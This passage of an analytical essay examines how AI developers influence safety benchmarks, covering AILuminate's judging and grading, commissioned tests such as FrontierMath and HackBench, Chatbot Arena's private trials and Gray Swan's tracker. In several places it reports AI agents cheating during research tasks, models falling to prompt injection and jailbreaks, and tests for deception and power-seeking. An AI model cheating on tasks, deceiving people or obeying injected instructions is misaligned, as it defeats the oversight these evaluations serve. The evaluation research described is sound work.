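Each answer goes to a group of judge models, which mark it as violating or not. Ghosh and colleagues chose a group because a single judge might favour systems from its own developer. The candidate judges included safety filters from Meta, Google, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI. MLCommons adapted some of the judges using answers that people at two hired companies had labelled. Three people labelled each answer, and the majority decided the final label.

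The makers could also make the judges stricter or more lenient in doubtful cases by setting a threshold on their uncertainty. A judge gives a probability *p* that an answer is safe, and its uncertainty is the entropy −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, this is about 0.06 when the judge is 99% sure and 0.67 when it is 60% sure. MLCommons chose to be strict, trying above all to avoid passing harmful answers and accepting that the judges would wrongly fail many harmless ones.

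That choice goes against developers' immediate interest in low failure rates. But MLCommons won't reveal which judges it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could put the same judges inside its product as a filter and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The reason is sound, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a member's model helps judge that member's own product.

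### Grades set against a reference system

MLCommons turns the failure rate into a grade by comparing it with that of a reference system. If *S* is the percentage of a system's answers that violate the standard, the relative ratio is *S*\* = *S*(system) / *S*(reference). The limits in the version 1.0 paper are:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | *S*\* is at most 0.5 |
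| Good | *S*\* is above 0.5 and below 1.5 |
| Fair | *S*\* is at least 1.5 and below 3 |
| Poor | *S*\* is 3 or more |

Suppose a chatbot fails 108 of the 12,000 official prompts, or 0.9%. If the reference system fails 2%, the ratio is 0.9/2 = 0.45 and the chatbot is rated Very Good. If the reference system fails 1%, the ratio is 0.9 and the same chatbot is rated only Good.

MLCommons sets the reference using the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the higher of their two failure rates, both overall and for each hazard. If those rates are 1% and 2%, the reference is 2% and the chatbot above is rated Very Good. If MLCommons used the lower rate instead, the chatbot would be rated Good.

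Ghosh and colleagues wanted a standard that developers could reach with current technology and that would rise as small models improved. The rule guarantees that at least two accessible systems get Good or better. A "Good" chatbot may be about as unsafe as a small free one, so the grade isn't a judgment about how much harm is tolerable. Large developers should find the standard fairly easy to meet, since they can spend much more on safety than most makers of small models. But a member that releases an unusually safe small model could raise the standard for everyone, including its own flagship.

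Unlike the other grades, Excellent depends on an absolute limit of 12 bad answers in 12,000. No tested system had reached it when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. Such a strict limit suggests that the consortium wanted more than flattering grades for its members.

By wrongly failing harmless answers, the strict judges can lower a good system's grade and raise a bad one's. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these errors do little damage to the grades because they also raise the reference's failure rate, but adding similar errors to both rates pulls their ratio towards 1. If the judges caught every harmful answer but also failed 0.5% of harmless ones, the chatbot's rate would rise from 0.9% to about 1.4%, and the reference's from 2% to about 2.5%. The ratio would go from 0.45 to 0.56, so the chatbot would drop from Very Good to Good. A bad system with a true rate of 6.5% would benefit,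 going from 3.25 (Poor) to 2.8 (Fair). The 0.5% is invented, but any error rate that the two systems share would move the ratio in the same direction. Even a perfect chatbot couldn't earn Excellent if the judges wrongly failed more than one in a thousand of its answers.

### Named grades and the rules for using them

Once MLCommons dropped the anonymity of version 0.5, members risked public embarrassment. For the first results, MLCommons picked products from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because they interested the public most, and an older model, OLMo, to show how hard the test was. Companies that sponsored the work "had the option to be included". A sponsor outside those four companies could therefore get publicity for a good product, or stay out of the table if it expected a poor grade. Google and Meta were on the list regardless of having paid.

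The way MLCommons ran the tests also helps companies that offer their models online. It tested some systems through the developers' own services, which can include extra safety filters that a model with open weights may lack. Buyers of the online service get those filters too, so the grade may describe the service correctly, but differences between grades can also reflect the filters rather than just the models.

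Developers that want to advertise a grade can't train a system to refuse whatever falls under the 12 hazards. This rule matters because AILuminate counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would otherwise get Excellent. The advertised product must also have the same instructions, weights and safety features as the tested one, and developers must mark results from retired versions as obsolete. Violators risk a public correction or a permanent ban, but enforcement relies partly on developers' own declarations, and a company with a bad grade might not mind being banned.

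### New languages, jailbreaks and agents

In February 2025, MLCommons released a French version of AILuminate at the Paris AI Action Summit, in partnership with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. It also lists a Chinese version, but by June 2026 it had published results only for English and French, and the Hindi version was still in development. Such versions need more than translation. MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to work with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write Hindi prompts about hate and sex crimes. It did so because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a layperson's knowledge of Indian culture.

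The jailbreak benchmark fills the largest gap in version 1.0 by adding attacks, some of which combine text with images. It keeps the same hazards and grading, and measures how much worse a system does under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models got Very Good or Good on the ordinary test, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. As of June 2026, MLCommons still called the jailbreak benchmark a draft, tested only models with open weights and withheld their names. It withholds names for all benchmarks in development, as it did for version 0.5. Still, this leaves members' products with named grades on the ordinary test but none on the harder jailbreak test.

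In June 2025, MLCommons announced a joint effort on agent reliability with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, including several universities. By December 2025, MLCommons had a prototype called the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder. On a specific task, an agent moves up the ladder by meeting reliability thresholds for a series of principles, one of which is staying within the boundaries set for it.

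The stated aim has broadened. The "AI Safety" working group is now called "AI Risk and Reliability", and MLCommons argues that more reliable AI would "both grow markets and protect society". When it presented the ladder, MLCommons complained that companies have been slow to adopt agents because they can't tell which ones to trust. This concern fits the interests of its members, who want to sell agents. Reliability and safety partly overlap, since an agent that never exceeds its permissions is also safer, but the public can learn little about whether someone could use a customer-service agent for fraud from a test of whether it does its job reliably.

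### Two reviews by people close to MLCommons

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the models used as judges were the main source of uncertainty in his analysis. He gave 36 AILuminate demonstration prompts to four chatbots: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. He dropped three refusals and had three judge models grade the remaining 141 answers repeatedly, with different wordings of the instructions.

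About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges disagreed mostly over the remaining borderline cases. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording. Wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

More prompts can't remove that uncertainty. In a simplified version of Messing's model, the variance of the average is *J*²/*M* + *I*²/*N*, where *J* is the spread between the *M* judges and *I* is the spread between the *N* items (here, prompts). Suppose *J* is 1 percentage point and *I* is 24. With one judge, going from 141 items to 12,000 cuts the item part of the standard error from 2 points to 0.2, but the judge part stays at 1 point. Using three judges reduces the judge part to about 0.6. In Messing's own projection, three judges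 and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error of the one-judge design, at nine times the cost.

His sample was tiny, and he used neither the official prompts nor MLCommons' secret judges, so the percentages don't apply directly to published grades. They do support the original decision to use several judges. According to Messing, however, MLCommons replaced the panel from version 1.2 onwards with its own evaluator, which always gives the same verdict on the same answer, though that verdict can still be wrong.

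A judge distorts relative grades more if it is stricter with some companies' models than with others than if it is equally strict with all of them, because part of a shared error cancels out. Messing's model doesn't capture these differences in strictness, so it can't show whether a judge favours its own developer's models. It also can't show whether the prompts cover the right harms.

MLCommons paid Messing's salary for this work. He also declares that he has accepted a job at Google DeepMind and has financial interests in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC. These ties give him reasons to favor the benchmark, yet he found that scores like AILuminate's are less certain than they look.

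The other review began inside the working group. While building version 0.5, its members had collected problems that could give people a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turned this collection into BenchRisk, a method for rating how reliable benchmarks are. According to MLCommons' *Resources*, observers from the working group developed BenchRisk with researchers at the UL Research Institutes, a safety-science non-profit. At least six of the BenchRisk paper's eleven authors also helped write the AILuminate paper.

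Ghosh and colleagues published an early version of this review as a questionnaire, listing about 50 ways a benchmark can fail and the remedies AILuminate had adopted. Some of the answers are unflattering. For example, MLCommons didn't search the internet for leaked test prompts, and it used no prompts from real conversations with chatbots. But "Peter and Kurt", presumably Mattson and MLCommons' Kurt Bollacker, themselves vouched for the answers. In one, they affirm that the judges rarely fail acceptable responses, but the paper's main text describes the rate of such errors as high.

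None of the entries covers whether the people who choose the hazards have a stake in the results. The standard checklist for drug trials similarly failed to capture industry bias.

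## Benchmarks built or paid for by the companies they test

Any company in the AILuminate group could object to a design that suited a rival. A developer that writes a benchmark alone, or pays an outside group to write it, has no rivals to persuade, so its influence on the benchmark should be easier to find.

### Safety benchmarks that developers wrote

Meta published CyberSecEval in December 2023. The first version measured how often a model writes insecure code and how often it agrees to help with a cyberattack. Meta ran it on its own Llama models and on OpenAI's GPT models. On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests for help with attacks. Later versions added tests of prompt injection and measured how often a model refuses harmless requests. CyberSecEval covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't measure other safety risks, such as how a model responds to a suicidal teenager.

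OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests whether medical advice is correct, which AILuminate doesn't. A group of 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging replies in 5,000 realistic conversations. A reply might gain points for telling someone to call an ambulance and lose points for a wrong dose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides which criteria each reply meets. HealthBench grades only the last reply in each conversation and doesn't measure what patients do with the advice. But it was expensive to write and covers a subject with legal risk, which is evidence against the idea that companies only write cheap tests of harmless subjects. Competitors use it too. The Chinese developer Baichuan, for example, advertised its medical model M2 with a HealthBench score.

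Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, is a tool for making tests. One model plays the user and invents a situation in which the tested model could misbehave, and another model scores the conversation for conduct such as deception and power-seeking. Every run produces new conversations, so two people who use Petri may get different results. Whoever writes the starting instructions decides which misconduct it tests for.

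In October 2026 Meta released HackBench, which tests how well models detect cheating by other AI systems. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), the Meta team collected 169 logs of AI agents doing research. Cheating had occurred naturally in 41 of them, and the team inserted it into the other 128. An average log has 264 commands, typically with only one instance of cheating. Models must identify the exact command, and their F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged commands that were cheating and *R* is the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 64.88 out of 100, ahead of Meta's own Muse Wonder with 61.47. HackBench doesn't measure how often a model cheats, so a model that scores well could still cheat.

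A rival's model won Meta's test. OpenAI's o3 came first in the original results of OpenAI's HealthBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came narrowly first in the original results of Anthropic's Petri. Three results are too few to show a pattern, and a company's model may win the company's own test only because the company had already worked hard on the subject.

Selection is harder to rule out. A company can try a new test on its own models before deciding whether to publish it. If it wrote five tests and released only the two on which its models did well, the public would get a flattering picture of the models even if both tests were sound. Oostrom found this kind of selection in drug trials, where she could look up unpublished results, but nobody outside the companies has a list of their unpublished benchmarks.

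A company can also write the list of hazards and leave the testing to others. Nvidia did this in December 2026 with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and members of an industry alliance. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Nvidia and Microsoft wrote the risk taxonomy and that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has built it into its Safety Index. Buyers see an independent company's name on the index, although two developers defined the risks.

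Model Risk Bench also offers training methods for reducing the risks it tests, so a developer can train a model using the same taxonomy that an outside index will use to grade it. This could make the model safer on the risks the taxonomy lists. It would also raise the model's grade even if the model did not improve on the risks that Nvidia and Microsoft left out.

### FrontierMath, a capability benchmark that OpenAI paid for

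The clearest dispute over a commissioned benchmark involves FrontierMath, which tests mathematics rather than safety. The non-profit Epoch AI published this collection of very hard problems in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, up from less than 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

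Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained about this publicly, and some contributors said they weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Epoch's leaders said their contract had kept them from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and admitted they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

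Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for about 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. It had also promised verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch was still preparing the held-out set when OpenAI announced its score, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own report of the result.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the model version or settings that do best on those problems. A held-out set helps because Epoch can compare a model's results on problems whose solutions the developer has with its results on problems whose solutions the developer lacks. With 50 held-out problems, however, this comparison can detect only large differences. If a model's true solve rate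 is 25% on both kinds, the standard error of its score is 6.1 points on 50 problems and 2.7 points on 250. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so a gap would have to exceed roughly 13 points to be distinguishable from chance.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used more computing power and that the two tests used different versions of the problem set. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score shows how much a developer's choices can affect the results it reports for its own model, but given these differences, it is not evidence of cheating.

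FrontierMath is weak evidence that funders change what a benchmark measures, because the critics didn't claim that OpenAI had changed which mathematics it tested. OpenAI's funding got it access to the problems, and its involvement was kept undisclosed for a time. Access could matter more in a safety benchmark, because a developer that has seen a list of harmful prompts can quickly train a model to refuse them, while making a model better at research mathematics takes a lot of work. Disclosing the funding would not prevent that training, but it would let contributors decide whether to help and readers decide how far to trust the score.

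### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is another capability test, and companies influenced it through the rules for taking part. As Truong, Wang and colleagues describe in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns thousands of votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess.

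In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests, which involved 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also looked for models that companies were testing privately, and identified the makers of many by asking the models who had built them. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests several versions privately can publish its best score and withdraw the rest.

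Picking the best score from several versions of a model can raise the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a trial score with a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above the models' true level by luck alone. To check how much luck matters in practice, the researchers submitted the same small model twice under different names, and the two scores differed by 17 points.

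Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data from these contests and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with open weights had received 29.7% between them. This data is valuable because it shows what voters ask and like. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge exam barely changed. The experiment didn't measure performance on the live leaderboard, so a developer might not gain as much there.

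The operators replied that any developer could test private versions, that they had published this policy in March 2024, and that the researchers had undercounted open models. Their most important point was that a released model's public score comes from new votes. If so, luck in the private trials doesn't affect that score, and the developer gains only from having picked a version that voters actually prefer.

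That answer works only if the public can use the version that was ranked. In April 2025, the Llama 4 entry that came second on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model Meta released. The operators changed their policy and said Meta should have made this clearer.

Many of the researchers, including the first author, worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had its own models on the leaderboard. Working there gave them a motive to find fault and experience of using the site as a developer. The operators confirmed the private testing but disagreed with the researchers about whether it was unfair.

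A developer could use private trials on a safety leaderboard to compare several versions of a model with different refusal training, then release the one with the best grade. MLCommons guards against this by refusing to run its official test on demand.

### Public design and private content

Keeping test items secret prevents some of this gaming, but also makes it harder to find a slant. To address this, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content consists of the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys, and the method for combining results into a score. The design is what the makers want to measure and their evidence that the test measures it.

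They compare five tests:

| Test | Run by | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admissions exam | College Board | Private | Public, with validity studies |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | NIST | Private | Published protocols, few details of tasks |
| SEAL leaderboards | Scale AI | Private | Broad categories public |
| Chatbot Arena | LMSYS | New questions from users, public scoring formula | Moderately public |
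| HELM | Stanford University | Almost all public | Public |

The SAT comes closest to what Truong and colleagues recommend. The College Board keeps live questions secret, but it publishes what the exam covers and studies how well scores predict university grades. For a safety benchmark, the equivalent of those studies would be evidence that models with lower failure rates cause fewer incidents once people use them.

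Among tests of AI systems, NIST's face recognition test comes closest to being independent of the companies it tests. Any company can submit an algorithm, and NIST, which sells no competing product, runs them all on the same hidden images. It has also reported that error rates differ between demographic groups, which vendors had little reason to publicize.

Scale AI is in a more difficult position because it sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues worry that its tests may resemble the data its clients buy, which would raise those clients' scores even if Scale AI acted honestly. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025.

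One of these leaderboards uses FORTRESS, a safety benchmark of more than 1,000 expert-written attacks about weapons, political violence and crime. According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, the company published 500 of the prompts and keeps a private set to guard against contamination. The benchmark pairs each attack with a harmless request on a similar subject, so a model that refuses everything gets a good risk score but a bad score for over-refusal. FORTRESS doesn't cover bias, privacy or bad medical advice, and anyone can see that because Scale AI publishes its three subject areas. A public design helps detect company influence mainly because readers can check the list of hazards for gaps without seeing any of the prompts.

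Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to argue for secrecy. In one model, by Ederer and colleagues, an evaluator hides how much each part of a test counts. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of prompts on violent crime and 10% on medical advice, and its developer has enough staff to cut these failure rates by a total of ten percentage points. If violent crime counts for 80% of the score, the developer should put everyone on violent crime, which would give an overall failure rate of 2%, compared with 5% if the staff were divided equally.

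Now suppose the evaluator tosses a coin to decide which of the two hazards counts for 80%, and tells the developer about the toss but not the result. Assigning all the staff to violent crime now gives either 2% or 8%, averaging 5%, while dividing them between the hazards gives 5% for certain. A cautious developer will therefore work on both. This result depends on the developer's caution, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions can favour openness.

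Keeping a benchmark's hazard weights secret helps only if no developer knows them. A company that commissioned the benchmark and knew the weights could prepare for the most heavily weighted hazard while its rivals spread their effort. FrontierMath had this weakness, because OpenAI could read problems that were hidden from the public. A rule about private content therefore has to state who can see it, and it should exclude any funder that sells a tested model.

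The proposal is also unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content and say thresholds should stay hidden, but elsewhere they include scoring criteria in the design that benchmark makers should publish. Even readers who never see the questions need to know, for example, that AILuminate passes bad medical advice if it carries a disclaimer. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the criteria and pass mark but hide the test items and perhaps the judge model, as MLCommons does with AILuminate.

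In their case studies, Truong and colleagues judged trust themselves, without surveying users. Six of the seven researchers list Stanford, which makes HELM, as their affiliation, and the group rates trust in HELM as high. But they also criticise HELM because a developer can train on its published questions.

### Gray Swan, Nvidia and control over findings

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of model safety with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan says its researchers write the benchmarks, run them on each new model release and publish every result. They keep the test items private. The subjects include help with chemical and biological weapons, cheating by agents, flattery of users and manipulative design. Flattery and manipulative design arise in a product's ordinary behaviour, without a malicious user, and a company that only wanted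 to test the defences its customers prefer could have left them out.

Gray Swan developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes open models as well as chips. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its findings. These protections are separate, since a company can pay for its own tests and still let a partner edit the report, or take a partner's money under a contract that bars the partner from editing.

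Some results are bad for Nvidia. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the model most vulnerable to prompt injection. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Nvidia's models were also among the worst for cheating. This suggests that Gray Swan doesn't suppress results to please a partner. It is weaker evidence about the 12 joint benchmarks, because Nvidia doesn't appear to have helped write the tests of prompt injection or cheating.

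If the 15 prompt injection attempts were independent, a 94.3% chance that at least one succeeds would correspond to about 17% for a single attempt, and 2.3% to about 0.16%. Gemini would still do far better, but a headline figure of 17% would embarrass Nvidia much less. The tracker's front page reports the chemical and biological weapons tests as the chance of success in one attempt, so 94.3% for prompt injection can't be compared directly with 6% on one of those tests.

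In *Research-First AI Security*, Gray Swan offers testing and protection to "the frontier labs building" AI and to businesses that use it. It might be lenient with those labs to keep them as customers, but it might equally profit from alarming results, because companies with vulnerable models need protection. The tracker also includes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". This appears to be Gray Swan's own product, which would make that entry a first-party evaluation.

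Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter is also an OpenAI board member, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on the tracker, at 0.8%. Kolter's board seat isn't evidence that anyone adjusted this result, and Google's models did best on prompt injection. But outsiders can't rerun the tests because they include private items, so they have to rely more on the evaluator's reputation and rules.

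Other evaluators have written more detailed rules. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of the non-profit Transluce bars it from taking money that would give a funder editorial control or forbid a line of research. Transluce may accept payment from developers for evaluations, but must disclose that they were paid for and require the developer to do the same. It had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. The policy also reports income from developers' employees, which a rule covering only company payments would miss. In 2025, Transluce received no money directly from developers, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

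Companies have also begun to accept some limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They also allow Apollo to explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

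These rules are for organisations that inspect a company's models, but they would also suit commissioned benchmarks. A contract could let the funder correct technical errors while the outside authors kept the final say on hazards, pass marks and publication. It should also let the authors name the funder from the start, which Epoch's contract didn't. Even with these terms, an author who hopes for another commission may avoid annoying the funder.

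### A standards body planned by three developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon help set the rules for such work together. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said that companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

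According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also set the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners had not agreed on whether the body should run safety tests itself, or how it would divide the work with NIST's testing centre.

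The benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation could matter more than any single safety test. If the threshold is high, only developers of the strongest models would pay for evaluation, and the founders would mostly be regulating themselves. If it is low, smaller competitors would have to pay the same costs with less money. The planners expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round, though their models could come under the standards later. Critics quoted in the report fear that the body could shut competitors, especially open-source developers, out of writing the standards.

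Certifying auditors would give the founders indirect influence. An auditor that needs a certificate from a body run by three developers may hesitate to criticise those developers, even if each contract guarantees editorial independence. The founders could reduce this problem by giving outsiders a majority of the votes on certification and publishing the reasons for each refusal.

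## Which safety benchmarks companies use and report

A company's influence over a published benchmark matters less if companies use other tests to decide what to release. Two groups of researchers have asked people in the field about this. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who write safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university, between November 2025 and January 2026. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided not to.

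### What benchmark makers and users say

The benchmark makers often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had posted his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether model developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but gave up, partly because nobody told him it was useful. Only one of the five regularly updates his benchmark. He gives each dataset an expiry date because he assumes any prompt he publishes will soon end up in developers' training data.

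Industry participants told Li and colleagues that safety evaluations inform important decisions at their companies, but the evaluations they described were internal and drew on red-teaming, usage logs, and user feedback. One participant, with more than ten years' experience, said companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". He saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score, except that a good one lets a company say its product is fine. Another participant worried that benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety, because she had often found the tests to be poor.

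Five interviews can show that these practices and opinions exist, but not how common they are. Li and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and social media, so they weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample of five, an opinion voiced by one person could be shared by anywhere from under 1% to about 72% of benchmark makers (95% confidence interval). The researchers also warn that interviewees may want to appear competent. That should make them less likely to admit that they never updated a benchmark, so those admissions are fairly believable. The remark about public relations is weaker evidence, since it is one person's view of other people's motives.

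Hardy and colleagues' larger study found something similar, although most of its participants talked about benchmarks in general. In September 2024, the researchers interviewed eight people who worked on products, eight in research and three in policy, all in the United States. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as proof that a model was good enough to use.

A bad score tended to have more effect than a good one. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist who worked on safety tests said that when scores dropped, his colleagues worked late to try to get a better version ready before release. But a software developer had never seen anyone launch or cancel a product because of a benchmark. Companies may differ, or a bad score may delay a launch without deciding whether it happens.

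The scientist who worked on safety tests also told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarks didn't suit his employer, because the company defined safety by its own policy. If other companies work this way, their own definitions of harm already govern what they release, without their having to influence an outside benchmark. A public benchmark would then mainly affect buyers, regulators and journalists, who can't see the internal tests and whom a company would want to impress with a good score.

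### The few published tests that developers reported

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, reports that evaluators of leading models had used only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks by March 2024. The figures come from an early edition of the SafetyPrompts review. The other 90 may still be useful, since the review also includes datasets for training models and datasets on narrow subjects that a general developer might reasonably skip.

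In the later edition, Röttger and colleagues looked at which open datasets developers named when they released 29 leading models. They found 14, six of which appeared in only one release. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases, the most of any dataset, followed by the bias test BBQ with six. Anthropic's red-team attacks and two tests of toxic language appeared in three each. These five datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the datasets in the review came out in 2023 or later.

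The comparisons of model rankings found that scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, the two safety tests developers reported most often, partly reflect general ability, so a more capable model would probably do better on them. This is consistent with developers preferring flattering tests, but both tests were also well known and easy to run, and neither came from a company team working alone. Developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of capability, which they would have had little reason to do if they were using it to look safe.

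Kaiyom and colleagues recorded which of 24 models had published results on five tests: BBQ, HarmBench, XSTest, Anthropic's red-team attacks and SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts. Of the 120 pairs of model and test, 17 had a full published result, nine had a result only for an earlier version of the model, and 94 had none. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3.1, had no result on any of the five. No model had full results on more than three of the tests.

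These numbers are an inexact measure of developers' openness because they include results that a benchmark's makers published, and some of those may come from academics who tested the models themselves. They also exclude private tests. The rows for the largest Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models are empty, yet Röttger and colleagues found that both releases came with safety results, all from the developers' own undisclosed data. A buyer could see that Meta's model did well on Meta's test but couldn't compare that result with other models' results. The Stanford team filled the gaps by running all five tests on all 24 models.

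Companies' views of what counts as harm can also shape a university benchmark, even if no company pays for it or helps to write it. At Stanford, Kaiyom and colleagues based their risk categories on a taxonomy that researchers had compiled from AI developers' acceptable-use policies. These policies list what customers may not do with a product, such as commit fraud or harass someone, so they are a sensible source of hazards that the industry already recognises. But they are less likely to include harms that arise when a customer does nothing wrong, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

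### A count of 857 Chinese releases

The largest recent count of published safety results covers Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the main figures:

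| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| In neither group | 13 | 1.5% |

Only nine of the 31 results were available by launch day, so people could start using the other 22 models before they could read the results.

Press coverage doesn't explain the 13 releases that fit neither group. They may have come with general statements that the developer had trained or tested the model for safety, which SemiAnalysis didn't count as results. Or they may have come with results that the researchers couldn't match to one model. The uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, because counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share only to 5.1%.

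Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis accepted a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities as disclosure. SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and didn't extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. Suppose one company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest, while another releases a single model with the same tests. The first company's disclosure rate would be 10% and the second's would be 100%. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages to rank their safety.

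The low total may therefore partly reflect a large number of minor variants. The same study also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. The number of variants doesn't affect this second finding, because one thorough report on one flagship model would have changed it.

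A model could be among the 813 and still have gone through a demanding test, because SemiAnalysis limits its claim to the documents it examined. There are signs of testing that it wouldn't have counted. DeepSeek's general documentation describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks, as Arab48 notes, but doesn't tie results to a particular release. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025, but according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it has anonymised most of the results it has reported.

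*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* cites an anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release but doesn't disclose it. Outsiders can't check this. An unpublished test is little better than none for a buyer who has to choose a model now, but the difference is crucial for a researcher who wants to know whether companies neglect a hazard. SemiAnalysis's figures can't show whether a company skipped a test or ran it without publishing it.

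Chinese developers may have little confidence in domestic benchmarks. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that one researcher at a Chinese laboratory said they judged new models through Western evaluators because Chinese benchmarks weren't considered reliable. This is a single remark and seems to concern model quality in general, so it does little to explain why developers publish so few safety results.

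### The nearest figures for American developers

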